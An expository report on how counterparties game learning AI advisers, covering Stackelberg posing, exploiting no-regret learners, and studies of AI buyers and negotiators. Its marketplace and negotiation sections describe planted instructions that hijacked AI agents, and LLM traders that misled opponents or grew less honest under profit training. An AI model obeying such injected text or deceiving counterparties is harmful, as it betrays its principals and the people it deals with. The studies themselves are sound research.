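A defender who trusts what it learns does no better here than one who doesn't try to learn. The loss can be much larger in other games. In one from Gan and colleagues, a leader who trusts the follower's reports earns almost nothing, while one who ignores them earns 0.5.

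### A menu that allows for posing

The last row of the table shows their remedy. The defender commits in advance to a menu of patrol plans, one for each type of poacher it might identify, and chooses them knowing that poachers may pose as another type. In this example, the plans hardly change. The defender still patrols area 1 three-quarters of the time against a specialist, but patrols it just over half the time against a generalist. A generalist now prefers area 2, so anyone posing as a generalist has to attack area 2 as well. A specialist who does so gets −1/3 by the payoffs above (Gan and colleagues print −1), so it does better to be honest and get 0. The defender loses 0.005 against generalists but recovers 0.5 against specialists.

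A's adviser could use a menu too. Suppose that an able B would lose 7 by ending the subsidies at once, as before, but a struggling B would lose 12, which is more than access is worth. Either would lose 2 from a five-year phase-out. If the adviser grants full access for whichever reform it believes B can manage, an able B gains 3 by ending the subsidies at once and 8 by posing as a struggling country. A could instead offer full access for ending the subsidies at once and only partial access, worth 4, for a phase-out. Posing then brings the able B only 2, so it ends the subsidies at once. The struggling B still accepts the phase-out, but it gains 2 instead of 8, so a country that told the truth bears much of the burden of deterring false claims.

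The poaching menu works only if the specialist must keep pretending after the defender chooses a plan. If it could then attack area 1, it would again collect about 1. Gan and colleagues leave this case for later work. They expect that a menu could still guarantee the leader what a single plan for everyone would earn, but in the poaching example that is 0. A would face the same problem if B could pass as a struggling country during a review and then return to its old behaviour.

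The best menu can also be hard to find. Gan and colleagues prove that finding even a roughly optimal menu is NP-hard when there are many possible types. A computer can find one efficiently when there are only a few types, as there would be for an adviser that sorts partners into three or four groups.

Posing did surprisingly little damage in their simulations. In randomly generated games, a leader who naively trusted the follower usually earned almost as much as it would have with an honest one, because some followers' lies happened to help the leader. The damage grew with the number of follower types, and it was clearly larger when some types were more opposed to the leader than others. Such a mix is probably closer to A's situation, since A may not know whether B is a partner or a rival.

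### Inventing a type

*Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) lets the follower pretend to have any payoffs, rather than choose from a short list of types as in the models discussed so far.

One of their examples can be read as a bargain over a surplus of 1. The leader either takes the surplus or leaves it to the follower. The follower either stays or walks away to an outside offer worth 0.1, in which case the leader gets nothing. If the leader knows the offer's value, it takes the surplus 90% of the time, the most the follower will accept. On average, the follower earns 0.1 and the leader 0.9. But suppose the follower consistently behaves as if its outside offer were worth 0.99, walking away from any leader who takes the surplus more than 1% of the time. A leader that learns from this behaviour will take the surplus 1% of the time,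 so the follower earns 0.99 on average and the leader 0.01.

Birmpas and colleagues prove that a follower can bring about any outcome that gives the leader at least its maximin payoff, the amount it can secure even if the follower does its worst. The follower picks its favourite of these outcomes, then invents payoffs under which it would respond to other strategies in ways that hurt the leader, so the leader concludes that the chosen outcome is the best available. A computer can find suitable payoffs in polynomial time, so the computation remains manageable as games get larger.

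Several strategies may look equally good to the leader, and it might not choose the one the follower wanted. The follower can nearly always avoid this too. If the leader never has two equally good actions against the same response, the follower can find fake payoffs that leave the leader a single best strategy, while keeping its own loss as small as it likes.

In the poaching example, the defender's maximin payoff is about −0.0025. A specialist that could invent any payoffs could therefore raise its average only from 1 to about 1.005, so copying the generalist is close to the best lie. In the bargaining example, the maximin payoff is 0, and the follower can take nearly everything.

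The follower needs to know the leader's payoffs to work out which lie to tell, so knowing an adviser's objective helps a counterparty even if that objective is flawless. A bidder who knows only that the adviser learns from conduct could still bluff, but would have to guess which bluff would help most.

Birmpas and colleagues leave the leader's defence as an open problem, and think finding the best menu against unlimited lies would be very challenging. In practice, B's lies are limited because A has trade statistics and intelligence reports. For example, B cannot pass as a country with no steel industry if A can count its steel exports. Such independent information shortens the list of types B can imitate, which also makes a menu easier to compute.

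### Regret and swap regret

An adviser that deals with the same party hundreds of times may never decide what type of party it faces. It can instead record how well each action has done and favour the successful ones. Computer scientists judge such a learner by its regret, which is how much more it would have earned by sticking to the single best action throughout, with the other side's moves unchanged. A no-regret algorithm is one whose regret per round shrinks towards zero over time, whatever the other side does.

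Many well-known no-regret algorithms are mean-based, meaning that they nearly always play the action with the highest total payoff so far. If an adviser uses one, a counterparty that knows the adviser's payoffs can calculate the same totals and predict the adviser's next move.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, study what a clever opponent, the optimiser, can gain from this. The optimiser now has the leader's role. Its Stackelberg value is what it could earn per round by announcing a strategy and letting the learner respond. In their example, the optimiser chooses Top or Bottom and the learner chooses Left, Middle or Right. Each cell below gives the optimiser's payoff, then the learner's. The 0.01 stands for any small positive number.

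| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimiser would like to play Bottom while the learner plays Right, but it cannot bring this about by announcing a strategy. If it plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Middle, and the optimiser gets −2. If it plays Bottom half the time or less, it averages at most 0 whichever column the learner chooses. Its Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

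Over 1,000 rounds, it can do much better against a learner that always plays the action with the best total:

1. The optimiser plays Top for 500 rounds. The learner soon settles on Left, and the optimiser earns 0. By the end, Left has a total of 5, Right has 0 and Middle has −500.
2. The optimiser switches to Bottom. Left now loses 1 per round, so its lead is gone after 5 rounds.
3. The learner moves to Right, whose total is still 0. Middle is now the best response and gains 1 per round, but it started from −500 and catches up only at the very end.
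4. The learner therefore plays Right for the last 495 rounds, and the optimiser earns 2 in each.

The optimiser finishes with 990, or almost 1 per round. Other mean-based learners switch more gradually, but Deng and colleagues prove that the same plan works on all of them if the game is long enough.

The learner earned 0 in total, and no single action played in all 1,000 rounds would have earned more, so it has no regret by the usual measure. A principal who checked only regret would think the adviser had done well.

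Swap regret is a stricter test. For each action, it measures how much more the learner would have earned by playing the best replacement in the rounds when it played that action. The optimiser played Bottom in all 495 rounds when the learner played Right, so playing Middle in those rounds would have earned 495. The learner therefore has a swap regret of 495, even though it has no ordinary regret.

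Deng and colleagues prove that against a learner whose average swap regret shrinks to zero, the optimiser cannot average more than its Stackelberg value in the long run. In the rounds where the learner plays a given action, that action must be close to a best response to the optimiser's mix of moves in those rounds. Otherwise the learner's average swap regret would not vanish. The optimiser could have announced that mix openly, so it averages no more than its Stackelberg value in the rounds for each action, and therefore no more overall.

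This cap doesn't guarantee the learner a good result. Under a mild condition on the game, the optimiser can still get almost its Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner just by playing its best announced strategy in every round.

Ordinary no-regret learning is enough to enforce the cap when the two sides' payoffs always add up to the same amount or when the learner has only two actions. An adviser that can only grant or refuse access therefore resists this kind of manipulation, but one that can also grant access with inspections may not.

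### How strong the protection is

An adviser can keep its swap regret low by running a separate no-regret learner for each action, which judges only the rounds in which the adviser took that action. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, reviews this construction, due to Blum and Mansour, and gives a bound on the average swap regret that it leaves after n rounds:

2h √(k ln k / n)

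Here k is the number of actions and h is the size of the payoff range. With three actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, the bound falls to 0.1 after about 1,300 rounds. The algorithm may do better than its bound, but A's adviser would need about 110 years of monthly decisions to reach that guarantee. A procurement program that makes hundreds of similar purchases a day could reach it within a week or two.

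A learner with low swap regret may also let the optimiser earn well above its Stackelberg value for some time. Hartline gives a game in which the learner should play Right but loses only a small amount, ε, per round by playing Left. The optimiser earns 1 when the learner plays Left and 0 otherwise, and its Stackelberg value is 0. If ε is 0.01 and the learner's average regret is 0.005, the learner could be playing Left half the time, giving the optimiser 0.5 per round. The Stackelberg cap holds eventually, but the learner has little reason to correct a mistake that barely reduces its own payoff, however much the optimiser gains.

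The theorem also covers only games in which both sides know the payoffs and each makes one move per round. Hartline notes that stronger conditions than low swap regret are needed in Bayesian games, where a player has private information, and in extensive-form games, where players move several times in sequence. A trade negotiation involves both private information and a sequence of moves.

Hartline describes a result by Braverman and colleagues on a seller who repeatedly sets prices for an AI buyer that has private information and uses a mean-based algorithm. The seller can extract the buyer's full surplus, meaning everything the buyer would have gained from the purchases, which is more than the seller could earn from the best fixed price.

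Another problem is that regret treats the other side's moves as fixed. Hartline's basic model is stateless, so an action affects only the current round's payoff. But if A had refused access last year, B might have behaved differently this year. So an adviser can have no regret about any of its decisions, given what B did, and still have encouraged B to behave badly.

### When manipulation helps both sides

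Gan and colleagues use the prisoner's dilemma to show that a leader sometimes benefits from being easy to mislead. In this game, each player does better by defecting, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The leader must commit outright to cooperating or defecting. If it knows the follower's true payoffs, it defects, and both get −2. If the follower convinces it that he would answer cooperation with cooperation, it cooperates, and both get −1 as long as he then does the same.

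Both sides can also gain in a contract. Suppose a contractor's adviser chooses how much effort to put into a monthly job, and a success is worth 100 to the customer. The customer sees only whether the job succeeded, so it can pay a bonus for success but not for effort.

| Effort | Chance of success | Cost to the contractor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0 |
| Low | 15% | 2 |
| High | 40% | 22 |

The contractor needs a bonus of 40 to make low effort worthwhile and 80 to make high effort worthwhile. The customer would average 9 with a bonus of 40 and 8 with a bonus of 80, but it averages 10 with no bonus. The customer's best fixed contract therefore pays nothing, and the contractor earns 0.

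Now suppose the adviser is mean-based and chooses each month's effort from its record, before it knows that month's bonus. The customer sets the bonus slightly over 80 for the first half of the contract and at zero for the second. In the first half, the contractor makes a high effort and averages 10 a month, while the customer averages 8. When the bonus stops, high effort quickly loses its lead, but low effort has built up a better total than no effort and stays ahead of it almost to the end. The contractor therefore switches to low effort and loses 2 a month, while the customer averages 15.

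Over the whole contract, the customer averages 11.5 instead of 10, and the contractor averages 4 instead of 0. If the adviser had low swap regret, it would stop making an effort soon after the bonus stopped. In the long run, the customer could then average at most 10, which it gets by never offering a bonus, and the contractor would average 0.

This depends on the numbers, and the customer decides how to divide the gain. But it means a principal should compare its earnings with a manipulable adviser to what it would earn without one, rather than treat every successful manipulation as a loss.

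### Advisers built on language models

The theorems on regret apply to algorithms that choose from a fixed list of actions and see a numerical payoff after each round. A language model composes open-ended proposals, and its training doesn't guarantee that its regret or swap regret will shrink, so an adviser built on one cannot rely on the cap. The plan that beats mean-based learners may not work on it either, because that plan depends on predicting the learner from its running totals. A language model might adjust at once when the other side changes its behaviour, or it might keep acting on an old pattern for longer than any of these algorithms would.

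There is little direct evidence that a counterparty can steer a learning adviser. Hartline cites research in which pricing algorithms developed from language models set prices above the competitive level. He defines competitive behaviour as vanishing swap regret, so the high prices suggest that the algorithms lacked it. But the algorithms were acting as sellers, and their high prices do not show that a counterparty could steer them.

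In the TERMS-Bench haggling test described earlier, the leading models' estimates of the other trader did not improve over ten rounds. Such a model may be hard to mislead through gradual changes in behaviour, but it also learns little from an honest counterparty. B's behaviour might have more influence on the model in later negotiations, if A's officials retrain it on past cases or give it notes from them.

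The results on posing carry over better because they don't depend on how the adviser learns. If B behaves exactly as a struggling country would, a more capable model will only become more confident that B is struggling. A has to protect itself through the terms attached to each type, or through information that B doesn't control.

A principal could also have a no-swap-regret algorithm choose from a short list of options, much as Pactum's rule-based software calculates the offers, and use the language model only to word the messages. This protects only the choice among the listed options, and someone has to assign each option a payoff.

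Hartline describes a way for regulators to estimate a seller's swap regret from its observed prices, without seeing its source code. A principal could apply the same idea to its own adviser's log by grouping past decisions by the action taken and checking whether a different action would have done better in any group. In the example from Deng and colleagues, this would have exposed the problem within a few rounds of the learner's move to Right. The check requires an estimate of what the other actions would have earned. A can make that estimate for thousands of similar purchases but would struggle to do so for a few dozen trade reviews.

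## What experiments and field data show about gaming AI systems

The clearest real-world evidence that people adapt to machine readers comes from company reports. US public companies file annual and quarterly reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator, which posts them on its EDGAR website. Investment funds use software to download these reports in bulk, score their tone and trade on the results. *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening?* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) examines whether companies write differently when they expect software to read their reports.

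### Company filings written for machines

EDGAR's logs record the internet address behind every download. Cao and colleagues counted an address as a machine if it downloaded the filings of more than 50 companies in one day, and they also counted requests that the logs attribute to web crawlers. By this measure, machine downloads of annual and quarterly reports rose from about 361,000 in 2003 to 165 million in 2016, when they made up 78% of all downloads. The researchers estimated how many machine readers a company could expect for a new filing by averaging the machine downloads of its filings over roughly the previous year, so the wording of the new filing couldn't affect the estimate.

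The measure does seem to capture machines that analyse filings, although a machine can download a filing without analysing it. Five of the ten heaviest downloaders were hedge funds that trade by computer model, such as Two Sigma. Trading also started sooner after filings with more expected machine downloads. When expected downloads were one standard deviation higher, the first trade that correctly anticipated the price 15 minutes later came 13 to 22 seconds sooner.

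In 2011, the finance researchers Loughran and McDonald published a list of words that are negative in financial writing. Until then, researchers had mostly used a general Harvard dictionary, which counts words like "liability" as negative even though they are routine in accounts. The new list became the leading one for software that scores financial text, and any company could look it up. If companies were writing for machines, they should have begun avoiding words on the new list after 2011, but they had no new reason to avoid those on the Harvard list.

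The filings fit this prediction. On average, 1.63 of every 100 words in a filing were on the new list. After 2011, each additional standard deviation of expected machine downloads was associated with a further fall of 0.09 to 0.11 words per 100, or about one word per thousand. The use of words on the Harvard list did not fall in the same way. The gap between the two counts followed parallel trends at companies with many machine readers and companies with few before 2011, but the trends diverged afterwards.

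A drop of one word in a thousand is about 5% of the usual number of negative words, so most of the bad news stayed in. Cao and colleagues also list the words that companies dropped most, including "restatement", "misstatement" and "declined", which became 10 to 35% less frequent. This list is weaker evidence than the comparison between companies. The earlier period, 2004 to 2010, included the financial crisis, so companies may have written "restructuring" less often later because fewer were restructuring. The comparison between companies avoids this problem unless the companies that machines read most also recovered faster in ways that the study's controls for size, profitability and growth missed.

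Some of the adaptation helped readers. Companies that expected more machine downloads also laid out their filings so that software could extract tables and numbers more easily. In the terms used earlier, this is closer to improvement than to gaming, whereas replacing "misstatement" with a milder word does not change the accounts. Managers of these companies also sounded more positive and excited on conference calls, according to voice-analysis software. But there was no event like the 2011 list to help show whether expected machine readership caused this, and the managers may have had better news to report.

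Cao and colleagues mention anecdotal evidence that investor relations departments run draft reports through software before publishing them. These drafts work like the test offers described earlier, except that they never commit the company to anything. A language model that reads whole passages should be harder to mislead with synonyms than a program that counts words, because it can recognise a restatement even when the company calls it something else. But companies can also run their drafts through a language model and keep the version it rates most favourably.

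### Rewriting a product description for an AI buyer

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues tested the same kind of rewriting on AI models that choose products. They built a mock shopping site that showed eight competing products in two rows of four, with details from real Amazon listings, and asked a model to pick one for a typical person. They repeated this with three models and eight product categories, from toothpaste to washing machines.

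For each category and buyer model, the experiment had these steps:

1. The buyer chose a product 200 times, with the positions on the page shuffled each time.
2. The researchers picked one product at random from those that the buyer had chosen at least once.
3. A second model, acting for the seller, saw the page, the product's features and every product's share of the purchases. It rewrote the description, under instructions not to invent features.
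4. The buyer chose another 200 times, with the same shuffles and only that description changed.

| Buyer model | Average change in market share | Significant gains |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +2.7 points | Toilet paper +15.4, phone cover +9.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | +5.6 points | Mousepad +21.8, office lamp +16.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +4.8 points | Phone cover +23.6, toothpaste +9.0 |

In the other 18 of the 24 pairings, the rewrite made no statistically significant difference. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 24 at the usual 5% threshold, so luck doesn't explain all six. A seller who rewrites one description once will probably gain nothing measurable, but language models have made it almost free to keep trying, which makes written descriptions a weaker signal of quality.

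The seller's model had only a record of past choices, not the buyer model's objective, like country B studying the reviews of other countries. The experiment also does not show that buyers ended up with worse products. The rewritten description may have mentioned a real feature that the original left out, in which case the buyer was right to respond. Measuring harm would have required products of known quality and a rewrite that moved purchases towards the worse one.

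Other tests on the same site suggest that a seller could gain more by raising its rating. Allouah and colleagues randomly varied prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and positions, then estimated how much each mattered. A seller whose average rating was 0.1 higher could charge 67% more and be just as likely to sell to GPT-4.1. The figure was about a third for Claude Sonnet 4 and a quarter for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Buyers like these would give a seller a strong reason to build up or fake a rating, unlike the buyers in the simulated market with ratings described earlier, where good ratings earned sellers nothing.

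An "Overall Pick" label, which the platform would assign on a real site, raised the chance of selection from 10% to 20% with GPT-4.1, 24% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 43% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The label helped about as much as the extra 0.1 in rating with GPT-4.1, and more with the other two models.

Sellers also have to know which model the buyer uses. All three models favoured the top row of the page, but GPT-4.1 favoured the first column and Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference moved from the bottom row to the top. A description tuned to one version may therefore stop working after an update. This gives buyers some accidental protection, but they cannot easily correct the bias themselves, since telling the models to ignore position made little difference.

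### False claims and fast offers

Language models have become better at resisting openly false claims. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which AI assistants bought from AI agents representing restaurants or building contractors. In one set of tests, a business added false material to its description, such as awards it had not won, a claim of 50,000 satisfied customers, or a warning that its rivals' food was unsafe. Some versions contained text disguised as instructions to the assistant.

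Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by the manipulation. It also mostly failed against GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the more aggressive fake instructions had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market. The manipulative business typically received fewer than one of three possible payments from these models. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, did much worse, often sending all their payments to the manipulator when given fake instructions. Invented awards and customer numbers also worked on the two small models.

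A model could pass this test by ignoring every award that a business claims for itself. False claims would then be useless, but a restaurant with a real award would also gain nothing from mentioning it. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were in both studies, and both largely disregarded sellers' claims about themselves but responded strongly to the platform's "Overall Pick" label. This suggests that sellers will shift their effort from their own descriptions to whatever earns the platform's recommendation.

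The simpler tactic of answering first worked even on models that resisted lies. Bansal and colleagues found that, across all the models, the assistant accepted the first offer it received 60 to 100% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best at resisting false claims, took the first offer every time in some conditions. In the least extreme case, when hiring contractors, GPT-4.1 chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13%.

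Accepting the first offer does no harm if the later ones are no better. The competing businesses were identical in a related test of search-result order, and if they were identical here too, the models lost nothing by accepting the first offer. But in the full market, where businesses did differ, most models did worse when they had more businesses to choose from. When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, customers' total gains fell by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 4% with GPT-4o. Bansal and colleagues suggest that a longer list brings in more early offers from unsuitable businesses, which the assistants then accept. If A's adviser also tended to accept the first offer, a country could gain by submitting its proposal first, whatever the proposal contained.

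### Warmth and dominance in AI negotiators

A negotiating counterparty can also choose its manner. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Each agent negotiated with every other one over the price of a chair, the terms of a tenancy and a job offer, in about 120,000 negotiations altogether. GPT-4.5 rated how much each set of instructions emphasised warmth and dominance.

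Warm agents reached more deals. They also earned more points in the tenancy and job negotiations, where the two sides could gain by trading one issue for another. But among negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones, and dominant agents earned more than submissive ones.

Warm agents probably got less per deal partly because they closed deals that cold agents failed to make. If a cold agent reaches agreement only when there is plenty to divide, while a warm one also closes the difficult cases, the warm agent will average less per deal even if it bargains equally well. The researchers also didn't assign warmth at random, so people who wrote friendly instructions may have differed in other ways from people who wrote tough ones.

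Warmth also raised the other agent's satisfaction, which the competition scored. Warm agents said thank you more often and used more positive language, neither of which costs their principal money. An adviser that scored the quality of a relationship by how a conversation felt could therefore give a counterparty credit for being polite. This remains a guess, because the agents dealing with warm agents may also have been getting better terms, which could explain their satisfaction.

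The entry that claimed the most value for itself planted instructions in its messages that led opposing agents to reveal their positions, but those agents rated it among the worst to deal with. The best all-round entry had its agent analyse its goals, limits and opponent at length before negotiating. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations, claimed more value than 93% of entries, and ranked even higher on the other side's satisfaction. So a negotiator doesn't necessarily have to choose between getting good terms and satisfying the other side.

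### Knowing the other side's priorities without gaining from it

In the most direct test with language models, a counterparty often did not profit from learning what an adviser wants, although much of the theory in earlier sections implies that it will. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had a buyer and a seller negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including the price, delivery time, model, interior and warranty. Each side had secret weights for the terms, which the researchers drew afresh for each negotiation. In some negotiations, they gave one or both sides a ranked summary of what the other side cared about.

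Both sides ran on Qwen3-235B-A22B, a large open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The researchers repeated the experiments with DeepSeek-R1, another Chinese model. The table gives the Qwen results for 100 negotiations in each condition. A score of 0 means a side did no better than walking away, and a score of 1 means it got its ideal contract.

| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
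|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Telling the seller what the buyer wanted helped the buyer. The buyer's gain of 0.069 is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The seller's loss of 0.044 is less certain, at about 1.7 standard errors. Informed sellers appear to have gained nothing from the information and may well have lost by it. Informed buyers did about as well as uninformed ones.

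The models' written reasoning reflected the information they had been given. Cosentino and colleagues had another model read what each agent wrote before its offers, and compared the preferences mentioned there with the other side's true ones. By the middle of a negotiation, more than 70% of what informed buyers had written about the seller's preferences was correct. Sellers took longer to mention the buyer's priorities, but they too were more accurate when informed.

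The agents used these beliefs poorly when making offers. Sellers who believed the buyer badly wanted a luxury interior tended simply to offer it, whereas a good negotiator would have asked for a higher price in return. When an agent moved towards what it thought the other side wanted, its own most important terms usually stayed the same or got worse, especially for the side with the extra information. When the two sides wanted different options on terms such as the model or warranty, the buyer got its choice in 63 to 91% of cases. Sellers who gave way on the model or interior got almost the same price as sellers who didn't, with a difference of less than $1,000.

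The final price depended much more on the first price either side named than on how much the two sides cared about price. This was true even though these models had no rule to always split the difference, unlike the adviser in the earlier example against which a seller inflated its opening. A counterparty facing one of these models might therefore gain more from a high opening than from carefully studying its priorities.

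Cosentino and colleagues then tried to fix the problem by making each agent name something to give and something to ask for before every offer. Individual offers looked more sensible, but the agreements were no more efficient, and among informed agents the share of failed negotiations rose from 13% to 20%. In the competition, by contrast, an agent that prepared at length did very well. Preparing once for the whole negotiation may help more than planning each offer separately, though the two studies used different models, and the competition's best entry was selected from a large number of entries.

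In the TERMS-Bench haggling test, too, good estimates of the opponent did not guarantee good deals, but the models had to work out the opponent's type themselves. In the car negotiations, the models were told the opponent's type and still didn't benefit, which makes the gap between knowing the type and using that knowledge look much wider.

### Whether newer or specially trained models do better

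More recent models made a similar mistake in a simpler setting. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), buyers and sellers haggled over cheap groceries such as rice and soap. Each side had a limit, the most the buyer would pay or the least the seller would accept. In each round, both sides sent a message and a price at the same time. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. If they had no deal after six rounds, both got nothing.

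The researchers varied who knew the other side's limit, and each model played against a copy of itself. The table shows the average share of the possible gain each side captured over 80 negotiations.

| Model | Seller, neither side informed | Seller, only seller informed | Buyer, neither side informed | Buyer, only buyer informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47% | 29% | 53% | 32% |
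| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% | 28% | 52% | 35% |
| GPT-5.2 | 51% | 33% | 49% | 37% |
| GPT-5.5 | 56% | 41% | 44% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 60% | 42% | 40% | 35% |

Learning the other side's limit reduced a trader's share in all ten comparisons. Bargaining theory predicts the opposite, since a seller who knows the buyer will pay up to $2 can hold out for nearly $2. Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that the uninformed side opened with an ambitious price and the informed side conceded towards it. The opening price therefore mattered here too, and a trader who knew less seems to have been more willing to ask for a lot.

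The informed traders came out behind even though they misled fairly trusting opponents. A GPT-5.2 judge, which could see both true limits, rated their honesty on a scale where 0 means outright lies, 1 means misleading but technically true claims, and 2 means withholding information without lying. When only one side was informed, its average was between 1.0 and 1.3 for every model. In one example, a rice seller whose limit was $1.29 called $1.95 a fair price, which many people would consider ordinary sales talk. The uninformed traders scored between 2.2 and 2.7 for credulity, where 2 means weighing the other side's claims critically and 3 means tending to trust them.

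Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning with its own profit as the only reward. A buyer trained against sellers who didn't know its limit captured about 35 percentage points more of the possible gain than the untrained version. Training a seller moved prices by a similar amount in the seller's favor. With one of the two training methods, the average price rose above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money on average. The trained models also became less honest, by up to 0.72 on the judge's scale, although deception was not part of the reward.

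Each of these models trained against a fixed, untrained copy of the same model, which played the other role. A counterparty with a private copy of an adviser could do much the same, and a training run took at most a day on eight processors. The trained model may have learned the habits of that one opponent and might do less well against a different one, but that would matter little to a counterparty that only wants to beat one adviser.

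The five models in the grocery tests ranged from a small open model to leading commercial ones, and the more capable ones did not use their information any better. Some general-purpose models released since then may bargain better. Training helped even a small model a great deal, so the failures probably reflect how general-purpose models have learned to converse, perhaps with a habit of accommodating the other person, rather than a limit on what such systems can do.

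A counterparty doesn't have to use a language model to bargain. In the car negotiation, an ordinary program that knew both sides' weights could search the possible contracts for the best one for the seller that the buyer would still accept. Many of the tricks in earlier sections are also simpler than bargaining over ten terms at once. B, for example, only has to issue five easy decrees and wait for its score to pass 9.

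### Why there is no direct evidence about states

None of these studies involved a government. Companies changed real filings to suit machine readers, and sellers' software won sales from AI buyers in simulations. A trade ministry seeking access to A's market would have at least as strong a motive to game an AI system as a company seeking a better tone score. But advisers like A's are still hypothetical, so nobody has been able to observe a state gaming one.

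If governments began to rely on such advisers, gaming would be hard to document. Cao and colleagues had about 325,000 filings to analyse, a known release date for the word list, and the Harvard dictionary for comparison. By contrast, A's adviser might review a few dozen countries under a rule that A keeps secret. It is also much easier to detect a company replacing one word with another in an annual report than to explain a change in a government's behaviour, which could have many causes at once, such as an election or a recession.

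A could still look for the same pattern in its own records. Suppose its adviser begins to count decrees on a known date. If partners are reforming, signs of reform that the adviser doesn't count, such as export prices, should change along with the number of decrees. If decrees multiply but export prices don't change, the partners are probably responding to the adviser's rule. A would have to start recording export prices before the rule changed and keep them out of the score.

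## Changing the score, auditing and paying on results

Partners will game almost any measure that earns them something, and an adviser that drops every such measure may have little left to judge them by. It can often keep using a measure by giving it less weight, auditing some of what partners show, or holding back part of the reward until A can see what a partner's promises led to.

### Giving a measure less weight

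Suppose A's adviser offers each country a tariff cut that should match its natural level n, the level it would show if nothing depended on the score. The adviser sets the cut at b times the level shown, plus a constant that keeps the cuts right on average. As before, countries respond by showing a = n + bg. Gaming therefore enters twice, because b increases the exaggeration and then multiplies it. If n and g are unrelated and each has a variance of 1, the average squared error is:

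(1 − b)² + b⁴

The term (1 − b)² is the error from giving too little weight to real differences between countries, and b⁴ is the error from rewarding gaming ability.

| Adviser's approach | Weight b | (1 − b)² | b⁴ | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the measure | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Commits in advance to the best weight | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Keeps re-estimating the weight | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
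| Gives the measure full weight | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Full weight would be correct if no country gamed the scheme, so an adviser trained on records from before the scheme would choose it. Once countries respond, full weight does no better than giving every country the same cut.

An adviser that notices this can re-estimate the weight from new data. If the current weight is b, the weight that best fits the resulting data is 1/(1 + b²). If the weight starts at 1, the first new estimate is 0.5. Countries then exaggerate less, so the next estimate is 0.8, followed by 0.61 and 0.73. The weight settles at 0.68, the value that best fits the data it produces.

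Frankel and Kartik prove that an adviser able to commit in advance should use a lower weight. Near 0.68, where the fit is best, a slightly lower weight barely worsens the fit but makes every country exaggerate a little less. The lower weight is hard to keep. With b at 0.59, the data fit a weight of 0.74 best, so an analyst who studied the record would recommend an increase. That would be correct for the existing data, but countries would exaggerate more as soon as A took the advice. A therefore has to keep using a weight that looks wrong every year when checked against its own data.

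Commitment reduces the error by only about a tenth in this example. The reduction can be much larger when the countries with the highest natural levels are the worst at gaming. Frankel and Kartik describe an extreme case in which re-estimating is barely more accurate than ignoring the measure, while commitment is almost perfectly accurate.

One way to make the commitment hold is to hide the individual measures from the officials who decide. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) studies an intermediary that sees several measures and passes on a single score, as credit bureaus do. Officials who see only the score cannot raise the weight on one measure. They can still rescale the score, so it has to be right on average. As a result, the best score gives some measures too little weight and others too much. If officials could also commit to how they will use the measures, their decisions would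 be even more accurate.

A's restraint also helps only if it changes what B does. Frankel and Kartik point out that when many banks use the same credit data, a bank that underuses it only puts itself at a disadvantage. Similarly, if B is courting five large markets that all count decrees, it will keep issuing decrees whatever A's adviser does.

### A field test in Kenya

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2018), in *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, ran an experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Kenya to test weights that allow for gaming. An app recorded how they used their phones. The researchers first measured how hard each habit was to change by paying people to change it, for example offering 12 shillings for every incoming call. They then offered up to 1,000 shillings to anyone the app classified as a high earner. The app used either an ordinary statistical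 rule or one designed to allow for gaming.

The anticipating rule cut the weight on texts sent, which are easy to change, by almost three-quarters, but cut the weight on outgoing calls, which are over ten times as hard to change, by only 13%. When participants could see how the rule worked, the typical error in payments was $3.48 with the anticipating rule, 5% less than the $3.68 with the ordinary rule. Across all the traits the app tried to guess, the improvement was 12%.

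The evidence is encouraging but modest. The income result is based on fewer than 100 weekly observations for each rule, and phone use explained only about 3% of the differences in income to begin with. Still, the test shows that the method can work on real people who are trying to earn money from the rule.

Regular retraining was less reliable in the researchers' simulations. In one artificial example, a rule retrained after each round of gaming kept switching between two sets of weights. After 1,000 rounds, its squared error was still alternating between about 565 and 11,600, compared with about 2 for a rule that anticipated gaming.

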